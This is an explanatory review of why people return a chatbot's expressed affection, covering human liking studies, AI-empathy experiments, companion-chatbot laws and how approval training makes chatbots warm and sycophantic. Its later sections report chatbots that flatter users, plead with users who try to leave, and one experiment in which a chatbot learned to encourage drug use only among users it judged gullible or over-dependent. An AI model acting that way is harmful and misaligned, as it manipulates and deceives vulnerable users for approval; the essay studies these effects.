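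Mutual liking evidently doesn't fade with repetition among people who know each other well. In Kenny's figures, the correlation between two people's particular liking for each other is 0.12 when they have just met, 0.28 after a short acquaintance and 0.52 after a long one. Some of the increase may come from people dropping acquaintances who don't like them back, and long-standing friends have usually done other things for each other besides exchanging compliments.

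The other line of research is about uncertainty. Whitchurch and colleagues told 47 female undergraduates that male students at other universities had looked at their Facebook profiles and rated how well they expected to get along with each woman. Each woman then saw the invented profiles of four men. The experimenters told some women that these men had liked them best, others that the men had liked them about average, and the rest that it could be either.

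On an index of standardised ratings, attraction to the men averaged 0.12 among women who knew the men had liked them best and −0.62 among women who knew the men had liked them an average amount. This gap of 0.74 is larger than the standard deviation within either group. Unlike in Aronson and Worchel's experiment, nobody was insulted, and women still liked the men more when the men were keen on them.

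The uncertain women were the most attracted, at 0.57, as Whitchurch and colleagues had expected. They argue that people who are sure of good news explain it and get used to it, whereas people in doubt keep thinking about it. A woman who notices that she keeps thinking about a man may then conclude that she likes him. The uncertain women reported thinking about the men more than women who knew the men liked them best did, but the evidence that these thoughts caused the attraction was tentative. Women who knew that the men's liking was only average also reported thinking about them fairly often, yet liked them least.

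Whitchurch's doctoral dissertation, *When Honesty Isn't the Best Policy*, provides better evidence for the mechanism. When participants had another explanation for why they were thinking about the person, uncertainty no longer increased attraction.

By contrast, *Does uncertainty about a partner's romantic interest spice up relationships?* (Birnbaum, 2018) describes six studies in which uncertainty generally made partners less desirable. In one, participants chatted online with a confederate and then learned whether a final message from the confederate was waiting for them. Those who had a message found the confederate more desirable and were more interested in further contact. In another, members of couples kept daily records for 42 days. Feeling that their partner regarded them positively was associated with less uncertainty, which in turn was associated with more desire.

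The two sets of experiments created different doubts, and doubt may be exciting when all the possibilities are pleasant but off-putting when one of them hurts. For Whitchurch's participants, the worst possibility was that the men liked them an average amount. In Birnbaum's experiments, a participant whose chat partner had left no message could easily take this as rejection. Birnbaum also found that uncertainty did no damage when the confederate had expressed high interest by calling the participant "a nice distraction to a dull day" at the end of the chat.

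In the first study in *Further Exploring the Relation Between Uncertainty and Attraction* (Montoya, Faiella and colleagues, 2015), people liked those whose attraction to them was certain more than those whose attraction was uncertain. In the second, however, uncertainty increased attraction compared with a control condition, and a desire to reduce the uncertainty accounted for the increase. That desire seems closer to wanting, the drive to return to someone, than to liking. A woman can be eager to see a man again to learn what he thinks of her without finding him any more pleasant.

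Chatbot users may wonder whether the chatbot has feelings at all. None of these experiments created that doubt, because a woman wondering about a man's interest in her assumes that he has feelings of some kind. No further message from the chatbot will settle the question. If Whitchurch's mechanism applies, the doubt could keep the chatbot on users' minds and increase their attraction to it. If the doubt feels more like a threat of rejection, Birnbaum's results suggest that it would put them off.

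### Predictions for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot tells a user "I value you", and she knows that it is a machine and that it praises everyone. The reward explanation predicts that she will still like it more afterwards, because the pleasure of a compliment does not depend on its source. Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiment is the best support for this prediction. The benevolence explanation predicts a weaker effect, since a user who thinks the machine has no intentions can't infer good ones. There could still be some effect, because she might rely on the chatbot's consistent kindness much as she would on a person's goodwill. The selectivity explanation also predicts a weaker effect, because the compliment doesn't distinguish her from anyone else.

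An effect that shrinks but doesn't disappear would therefore fit several combinations of these explanations. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. For instance, they could tell all users that the speaker is a machine, but tell only half of them that it says the same things to everyone. A difference between the two groups would be evidence for selectivity, because both would have the same reason to doubt the machine's intentions.

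The table also includes uncertainty and gains in regard, but these are better understood as conditions that strengthen or weaken reciprocal liking than as complete explanations of it.

| Explanation | Why being liked increases liking | What should happen when the chatbot says "I value you" | What should make the effect stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Regard is pleasant and lifts self-esteem | The effect survives knowledge that the speaker is a machine | A user who feels bad about herself |
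| Benevolent intent | An admirer will probably treat you well | The effect weakens, and behaviour changes less than feeling | Conduct that matches the words, such as remembering and helping |
| Selectivity | Someone has singled you out | The effect weakens, especially for romantic declarations | Signs that the regard is specific to this user |
| Gain in regard | An increase matters more than a constant level | The effect is small if the chatbot has been affectionate from the start | Warmth that grows over time |
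| Uncertainty | Doubt keeps the admirer on your mind | The effect could go either way, depending on whether the doubt is pleasant or threatening | Doubt in which even the worst answer is harmless |

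## Expressed regard from a known machine

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested praise from a computer by having 41 people work with one on a cooperative task. Some received praise they could take as sincere, some received flattery that they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received only generic feedback.

The flattered participants were in a better mood than those who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, rated the interaction more highly and regarded the computer more warmly. Their answers were similar to those of participants who had received sincere praise.

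Unlike Aronson and Worchel, Fogg and Nass included a neutral group, so an insult can't explain the difference. The result supports the reward explanation. Participants knew the praise was unrelated to their performance and had little reason to expect goodwill from a 1990s computer, but they warmed to it anyway. They may not have dismissed the praise completely, though, since dismissing it would have left them no reason to think they had performed well. Chan and Sengupta's participants reacted similarly to a leaflet they recognised as flattery.

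Each group had only about 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between flattery and sincere praise, and it may have overestimated the effect of flattery. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers can have the same general effects as flattery from people. But all of their participants worked with a computer, so the comparison with people relies on earlier research.

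The computer also praised people's work, whereas companion chatbots often express feelings about the person. A user can enjoy "well done" from a machine as she might enjoy a high score in a game, without taking it as anyone's opinion of her. "I missed you" is different because it is true only if the chatbot has feelings about her.

### Social habits

One explanation for the result is that people treat computers as social actors. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, describe the early version of this theory, to which Nass contributed. It holds that people apply social habits to machines without thinking. They follow rules such as thanking someone for help or returning a compliment so often that the rules become automatic, and a machine that speaks or takes turns provides the cues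 that normally trigger them. For example, a driver may thank her satnav even though she knows it has no use for thanks.

If this is right, a user may return a chatbot's affection out of habit. She would do so even if she knew it was a program, because she wouldn't be thinking about that while she read. In its strongest form, the theory implies that people respond the same way to the same words, whoever they think wrote them.

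Researchers can test this by keeping a message's wording the same and changing who they tell participants wrote it. In several large experiments, this changed how participants responded, so habit is at most part of the explanation.

### The same conversation with two labels

Kleinert and colleagues used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Their 492 participants, all university students in Germany, did an online version for about 15 minutes. After answering each question, a student read an answer presented as a partner's. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand, some from students in a laboratory and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model they had asked to write as six invented students.

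In the first study, the researchers told everyone that the partner was human. Afterwards, students picked one of nine drawings of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner. Those who had discussed personal subjects, such as their most treasured memory, felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85), probably because the AI's answers revealed more about the supposed writer's self, feelings and relationships. After small talk there was no significant difference. So even a language model that is now outdated could make people feel close to a stranger, at least when they thought the stranger was human.

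The second study, with 334 students, covered only the personal questions and added the label. Some students were told they would talk to a person and others that they would talk to an AI. Under each label, about half read answers from people and the rest read answers from the AI.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness after the conversation | 4.17 | 3.72 |
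| Rise in closeness during it | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| Words the student wrote | 198 | 182 |
| Student's self-disclosure score | 34.1 | 34.1 |

The final gap in closeness, 0.45 points, is statistically significant but small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who believed their partner was human would feel closer about 57% of the time. The label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness.

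Closeness also rose almost as much with an AI label as with a human one. Subtracting the rises from the final scores suggests that more than half of the final gap, about 0.27 points, existed before the personal questions began, when students had exchanged only their names, ages, places of residence and subjects. This calculation is rough because the researchers adjusted the rises for age and gender, but it suggests that the AI label mostly reduced how close students felt at the start and had less effect on how much closer they grew afterwards.

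Students wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI. Kleinert and colleagues interpret this as lower motivation, which may have reduced closeness. Students who wrote more felt closer, with a correlation of 0.26, but feeling distant from a partner may also lead people to write less.

Since every student received one label or the other, we can't tell whether the AI label reduced closeness or the human label increased it. In an exploratory analysis, students who placed more value on the welfare of people and nature felt closer to a partner they thought was human, with a correlation of 0.24, but the correlation was only 0.02 for a supposed AI. The human label may therefore explain part of the gap in closeness, by prompting extra warmth that considerate people reserve for other people.

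The experiment's main weakness as a test of reciprocal liking is that the partners talked about themselves and never said they liked the student. Answering personal questions may also make people feel closer, regardless of what they read in return.

### What an AI label takes away

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in total. The messages in these studies were about the participant, which makes them more like a chatbot's expressions of regard. In the first study, as described in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025), people wrote about a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but people who thought theirs came from a human found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard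 deviations.

Zhao repeated this experiment with 272 people and a newer model, and found a somewhat larger difference of 0.47. On average, people still rated replies with an AI label above 8 out of 10 for empathy, though lower than replies they attributed to a person.

Rubin and colleagues found that replies labeled as human also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than replies labeled as AI. The pattern held for different language models, reply lengths and delays. Some participants might refuse on principle to call a machine "empathic" while finding its message just as comforting, but that can't fully explain the lower empathy ratings for AI-labeled replies.

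The size of the loss depended on what the message expressed. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that researchers had the AI write replies that expressed understanding of the participant's feelings, replies that expressed sharing those feelings, and replies that expressed care and a wish to help. People rated the understanding replies almost the same under either label, but they rated the sharing and caring replies as less empathic when they thought an AI had written them. Zhao also found a small, statistically nonsignificant gap for understanding and larger gaps for sharing and caring.

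The results look more like a specific judgement about what a machine can do than a general dislike of AI, which would probably lower the ratings of all three types. A chatbot can plausibly work out that you are upset about your job, and its reply is evidence that it has, but the sentence "I care about you" is not evidence that it cares.

Much of the regard that companion chatbots express is in statements of caring. In the invented exchange at the start, the chatbot told the woman that it had noticed her bad day and that she mattered to it. These results suggest that if she knows she is talking to a machine, the first statement would keep most of its value and the second would lose more. Perceived responsiveness, the sense that a partner understands, accepts and cares about what one has said, should also partly survive because understanding is one of its components.

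Even so, warmth from a machine has some effect. Label experiments keep the message the same and change the supposed speaker, but testing reciprocal liking requires keeping the speaker a machine and changing only its warmth. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports such a comparison. People felt 0.76 points closer to the warmest version of a language model than to the least warm. The difference in closeness between the most and least competent versions was 0.41 points.

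The experiment also varied two kinds of empathy. Going from the lowest to the highest level of emotional empathy raised closeness by 0.27 points, and the same change in the model's apparent understanding raised it by 0.24. So emotional empathy from an AI means something to people, although a warm manner involves more than telling someone you value them.

### Preferring a person anyway

AI writes well enough to offset much of the drop in ratings that comes from labeling its text as AI-written. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, review research in which people rated AI's language as more empathic than human language, but gave lower ratings to text they believed came from an AI.

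The two effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt more heard when they thought a human had replied. But when the researchers labelled every reply truthfully, people felt equally heard by the AI and by the humans. The truthfully labelled comparison is closer to the choice a chatbot user faces, because the people she could talk to instead may not express sympathy as fluently.

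In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a later one from a human, and many still chose to wait for the human. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings and care more. Some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written, even if nobody replied.

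Similarly, Montoya and Insko's participants returned an admirer's warm feelings more readily than they acted on them. So people who rate a chatbot's kindness highly won't necessarily seek it out when they have an alternative, though someone upset at three in the morning may not have one.

### Perry's explanation

Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on the nine studies with Rubin, has proposed a reason for the loss of value. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she argues that receiving real empathy helps people predict a relationship, because they update their expectations about how close it will be and how committed the other person will be. Empathy that takes little effort, or is automated or outsourced, is less useful for making these predictions.

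Suppose a friend leaves her own birthday dinner to take your call after a breakup. Her words may be clumsy, but she has given something up for you, so you can expect her to help again. Researchers call this a costly signal. It is informative because someone who didn't care would be unlikely to make that sacrifice. A chatbot gives up nothing to write a sympathetic message, and could send the same message to anyone.

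Perry's (2026) conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, reported experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder had made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt. Consistent with this, Rubin and colleagues also found that when participants suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, they found it less empathic and supportive. Such help would presumably have saved the writer some effort. Zhao did not find a significant effect of this suspicion, but had a much smaller sample.

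Perry's account closely resembles the benevolent-intent explanation. It also fits the greater loss for sharing and caring, since those messages imply something about what the writer will do later. Recognising that someone is upset implies less about the future, because a perceptive stranger can do it and never speak to you again.

Companion chatbots are an odd case for the theory because users can often predict their behavior well. The chatbot will probably answer tomorrow, and just as quickly, whether or not it has said "you matter to me", so the statement gives the user little new information about whether she can rely on it. By this reasoning, she might come to rely on the chatbot's availability without its affectionate words contributing much. She may also distrust the company that runs it, which is a separate reason to doubt the words.

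Perry explains why people value regard less when it comes from a machine, but not why they value it at all. Fogg and Nass's participants liked a computer more after it gave them praise that took no effort and predicted nothing. People may value such praise because compliments are pleasant, or because they respond to compliments out of habit.

### Attachment without belief in a person

Most participants in these experiments had not sought out a chatbot. They read and rated a few messages under a randomly assigned label. People like Vera have chosen a chatbot and talked to it for months. Those who find a machine's affection hollow probably quit early, so the remaining users are likely to be the people who mind least. The average loss of value in an experiment may therefore overstate the loss for these users. For the same reason, their experiences don't show how most people would respond.

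For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, and interviewed 15 from each group. All of them had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The interviewees struggled with what the researchers call bounded personhood, forming deep attachments to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities.

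Replika users in the survey showed a similar combination. On average, they rated their love for the chatbot 6.6 out of 10, compared with 2.4 among ChatGPT users. But they rated its personhood an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. Only 27% believed that any AI is already sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences.

Users outside this 27% also reported love for their chatbots. Even if everyone in the 27% had given the maximum rating of 10, the other 73% would still have averaged about 5.4, more than double the figure for ChatGPT users. So a user can love a chatbot without believing that today's AI has experiences.

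Many Replika users may be unsure whether their chatbot is sentient, rather than convinced that it isn't. They rated the sentience of their own chatbot much higher than ChatGPT users did (5.4 against 2.1), and 56% expected AI to become sentient in the future. Beliefs about AI consciousness may also shift after a month of use. Chen and colleagues' idea of emotional realism, in which an AI feels sincere to users who know it is an AI, describes this state better than simply saying that users do or don't believe the chatbot is sentient.

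*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, similarly found that people attached emotional importance to their exchanges with AI while knowing they were artificial. The college students in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) described ChatGPT as a safe place to discuss feelings, because it didn't judge them, but not as a full replacement for human closeness. Time may matter more than these first impressions suggest, since a chatbot designed to invite a bond increased attachment in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

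None of this shows that the chatbot's affection caused the attachment. Manoli and colleagues' users also liked its constant availability and endless tolerance, which are not human qualities. For some users, knowing that it is a machine may be part of the attraction. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo's argument that people confide in chatbots precisely because a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn a school or workplace against them. People tend to feel closer to someone they confide in.

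Kleinert and colleagues' data don't show that people disclose more to a machine at a first meeting. Students disclosed about as much to a supposed AI as to a supposed person. But the measure only counted words about the self, emotions and social life, so it would not distinguish a happy childhood memory from a secret that could get someone fired. Students answering set questions for a study also have less to lose than someone confessing to colleagues. The safety of confiding in a machine may matter more when the secret is dangerous.

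### Laws that require reminders

Twelve American states have companion chatbot laws, all of which require clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

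States differ on how often the notice must be repeated. New York requires it at the start of every interaction and every three hours during it, for users of all ages, according to Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*. California requires the three-hourly reminder for users the operator knows are minors. That reminder must also suggest taking a break, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Washington will also require reminders every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), and companies will have to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

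A reminder that appears only after three hours of continuous conversation will miss many of the people lawmakers want to protect. In Milton and colleagues' study, feeling dependent was associated with frequent use, not with long sessions. A teenager who opens the app for ten minutes at a time, twenty times a day, would never see the reminder. She would see New York's notice at the start of each interaction, but she might soon stop reading it.

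These rules assume that people become less attached if they remember that their partner can't feel human emotion. Reminders are meant to break the second link in the causal chain, in which the user takes the chatbot's words as regard. The label experiments offer some support for this, since people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. But the effect was small, and the label told participants something they would not otherwise have known. Most companion users already know they are talking to a machine. A reminder can bring that fact to mind, but this is a weaker intervention than revealing it for the first time.

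Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may fail or do harm. A lonely person may feel more alone when told that her only source of support isn't human. Users can feel both comforted by a chatbot and sad that it is artificial, and a badly timed reminder could deepen that sadness. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts. Reminders could also increase attachment if they encourage people to confide more. The researchers think reminders may be useful in less emotional conversations, and call for research on when to send or pause them.

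Their paper is an opinion piece, and nobody appears to have tested these reminders directly in a trial with companion users. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence. A trial would need to measure both distress and liking, since a reminder could reduce one while increasing the other.

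Newer laws go beyond disclosure. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires companies to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. New York went further in October with a law that restricts what chatbots can express to users under 18. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law's twelve prohibited behaviours include flattery, sycophancy and simulated emotional relationships. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the sponsor's memo as objecting to chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, which makes those users feel guilty and prolongs their use.

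This law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, acts on the first step in the chain by removing the expression of regard instead of reminding the user what produced it. If expressed affection increases attachment even in people who know it comes from a machine, removing it should reduce attachment more than labelling it does. The law may do little for a teenager who depends on the chatbot mainly because it is always available.

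## Affection shaped by training and commercial design

New York can order companies to stop simulating affection for minors because the companies control most of what makes a chatbot express affection. They decide how to train the model and which instructions to give it, and users can often add instructions too. A user who knows this has more reason to doubt a chatbot's "you matter to me" than one who knows only that she is talking to a machine.

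### How approval becomes warmth

A language model first learns to predict all kinds of text, so it can write "I missed you" as easily as "I'm a program and can't miss anyone". Later training changes how often it writes each. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually trains a model on examples of good responses, then has it answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine signals such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

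Developers often measure approval by comparison. Suppose a user writes that her manager ignored her all day, and the model drafts two replies. Both suggest how she might raise the problem, and one adds that it is always glad to hear from her. Human raters pick the reply they prefer. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. The gap between two scores should match how often raters prefer one reply to the other. A widely used formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

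chance of choosing the warm reply = 1 / (1 + e^(plain score − warm score))

If raters choose the warm reply 60% of the time, its score has to be about 0.41 higher.

The developer then tunes the chatbot to score well without drifting too far from how it wrote before. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version, in which the tuned chatbot gives each reply a probability proportional to:

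original probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the chatbot originally wrote the warm and plain replies equally often, after training it would write the warm one 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. Raters who pick the warm reply only 60% of the time can therefore produce a chatbot that writes it almost every time, even if nobody at the company wants an affectionate chatbot.

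Shapira and colleagues applied this reasoning to agreement, not affection. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then produced 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several new replies. As the number of candidates grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

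Training on approval doesn't always produce flattery. It did so here where the reward model already favoured agreement, but on most prompts the reward model favoured correction. Raters can also check a factual mistake against the correct answer. No such check exists for "I'm always glad to hear from you", so raters who enjoy the phrase have little reason to mark it down.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer the reply that feels more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. They haven't tested this, but when a company trains on reactions from its own users, the raters are the people who wrote the prompts.

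### Hearts, return visits and vulnerable users

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions. Users of its Meta AI assistant can react to a message with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then tuned three versions of a chatbot for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts no weight in the first, a small weight in the second and a larger weight in the third.

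In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the small weight produced 9.7% more hearts than no weight, and the larger one produced 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to those of a companion chatbot.

The version with the larger weight also began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!". Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one conversation, the user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the chatbot kept wishing them well and saying goodbye. "Sending love" expresses affection, but here it plainly had nothing to do with the user.

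The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1.00 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. The few users who press the heart button influenced how the chatbot spoke to everyone else. Hearts are also a better measure of liking than of dependence. New users who gave proportionally more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who enjoy a chatbot would probably both press the button and come back, whatever its tone.

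Training on approval can also work against keeping people in the conversation. In Han and colleagues' study, both versions tuned for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't, and they tended to close the conversation, unlike chatbots that plead with users who try to leave.

Developers can optimise chatbots directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes an early attempt, in which a reward model picked the replies most likely to hold users' interest. Using the reward model raised user retention for a small open language model by over 30%. This shows that choosing replies for their appeal can bring people back, but not that the appeal was affection, since a chatbot can also hold someone's interest with a good adventure story.

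Average results can hide what such training does to particular users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports training chatbots on positive or negative feedback from users played by another language model. Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background descriptions implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on it, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

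The researchers had written the vulnerability into those descriptions, so their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. Still, if a few lonely users strongly reward declarations of love, a chatbot could learn to declare love mainly to those users. A company that tested the chatbot on typical customers might then notice very little of this behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

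OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The company released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the earlier version.

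OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the chatbot's memory of a user could sometimes make the effects worse.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company released the model based on the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

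Commercial goals may have made such a decision easier. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. But people had strong feelings about the chatbot before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were receiving emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

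The episode is good evidence that user feedback can help make a chatbot more flattering, but it is weak evidence about dependence. The update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI's account doesn't report whether users became fonder of the chatbot or missed the flattering version afterwards.

### Warmth by instruction

The GPT-4o update was one release by one company. Kirk and colleagues looked for a wider trend by giving 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which means behaviour that invites a bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year.

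This is what we would expect if training on approval favours warmth, but companies have also tried to make their models warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) notes that OpenAI trains models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romance. We can't tell from the trend how much of the warmth developers intended.

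A developer can also make a chatbot warmer without further training, by writing a persona instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. For an experiment on flattery, Sun and Wang (2026, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*) told GPT-4o to keep a warm and encouraging tone and use phrases such as "That's an excellent point!". Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*) built a companion called Day and instructed it to talk like a friend, refer to past conversations and be curious about the user's life.

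Users also write persona instructions when they type something like "be affectionate and call me by my nickname" into a settings box. Vera's customised Claude combines a company's training with a persona that developed around one user. She couldn't tell how much of a tender message came from the training and how much from the persona.

### Agreement is not regard

Sycophancy covers both flattery and agreement, and both are easy to confuse with affection. Agreement concerns what a person thinks or does, while affection concerns the person, so either can occur without the other. A friend who tells you that you were cruel to your brother may say so because she cares about you both, and a salesman who agrees with everything you say about cars may not care about you.

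Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this without literally agreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it affirms her actions even though it contradicts what she said.

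The researchers first tested 11 models from several companies and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

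Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how this affects people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

Participants who got the sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI 6 to 9% more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues treat this as promoting dependence. But intending to ask a chatbot for advice again is closer to customer satisfaction than to dependence, and none of these measures captures distress when the chatbot is unavailable.

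As in Aronson and Worchel's experiment, there was no neutral group, so the 13% could be partly due to people reacting badly to criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply for a good reason, because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval.

One of the experiments, with 804 people, tested affirmation and warmth separately. Half the replies were friendly and human-like, with signs of emotion and personal connection, and half were neutral and machine-like. Affirming the participant's behaviour increased trust and the intention to return, but the warm style had no significant overall effect on either.

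This counts against reciprocal liking as the explanation for these results. If people wanted to return because they felt liked, the friendly style should have helped. The evidence is not decisive, because participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute, and a friendly tone is weaker than being told that someone values you. In an experiment described earlier, people did feel closer to a warmer language model. People may trust a chatbot because it takes their side and feel close to it because it is kind.

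Outside experiments, chatbot users rarely get warmth without agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer, then trained five models on them. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, and warmth reduced accuracy most when the user expressed sadness. When the researchers trained three of the models to be cold instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so retraining alone didn't cause the drop in accuracy.

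For the woman whose work went badly and went unnoticed, this means a chatbot trained to be kind may also be more likely to tell her that her manager is entirely to blame. If she grows fond of it, she isn't necessarily returning its affection. She may like it because it agrees with her, or she may take its agreement as a sign that it likes her, as Condon's students did with strangers.

### Three senses of "engineered"

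People who dismiss a bond with a chatbot as engineered sometimes mean that no feeling need lie behind the chatbot's words, that a company profits from them, or that the user asked for them. Each claim can be true without the others. A nurse earns her living by looking after people and may still care about them. A widower may ask his sister to tell him he was a good husband, and she may mean it when she does. A free chatbot run by volunteers could say "I love you" with no feeling behind it and no profit to anyone.

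An admirer's lack of feeling should weaken returned liking somewhat, because there is no goodwill to infer. Telling people that they are talking to an AI already has a small effect of this kind, and learning how the chatbot was trained could add to it. A user who knows that her partner is a machine may still think that its tender sentences must come from something like tenderness. If she learns that raters preferred tender sentences during training, she has another explanation for them. The sentences then become weaker evidence of feeling, though this doesn't prove that nothing lies behind them, since parents also praise children for being kind and some of those children become kind.

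The profit motive should weaken returned liking most, because it is the only one of the three that gives the user a reason to expect bad treatment. A machine without feelings can still be reliably helpful. But if a company earns more when a user returns more often, its chatbot may say it misses her when she ought to be asleep. People are suspicious of ingratiation for the same reason, since the flatterer wants something from them.

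Knowing that a chatbot's affection serves a commercial motive may weaken users' liking less than it should, for two reasons. Research on human flattery suggests that people often enjoy compliments even when the motive is obvious. Users can also blame the company rather than the chatbot, much as a customer can like a barista but resent the coffee chain.

A user's own request for affection should matter least. The request does make the chatbot's words less informative, because a chatbot told to be devoted would sound devoted however she behaved. But nobody has deceived her, and the chatbot is treating her as she asked. She loses the pleasure of spontaneous affection, and perhaps the sense of having earned it, but gets something that suits her better than a stranger's compliments would.

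### What users suspect

Sun and Wang's experiment offers a partial test because it measured how authentic people found a chatbot. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot's tone was either complimentary or neutral, and it either came to agree with the participant or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated its authenticity on a seven-point scale, including whether it seemed insincere and whether it was pretending to please its users.

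| | Chatbot adopted the user's opinion | Chatbot kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
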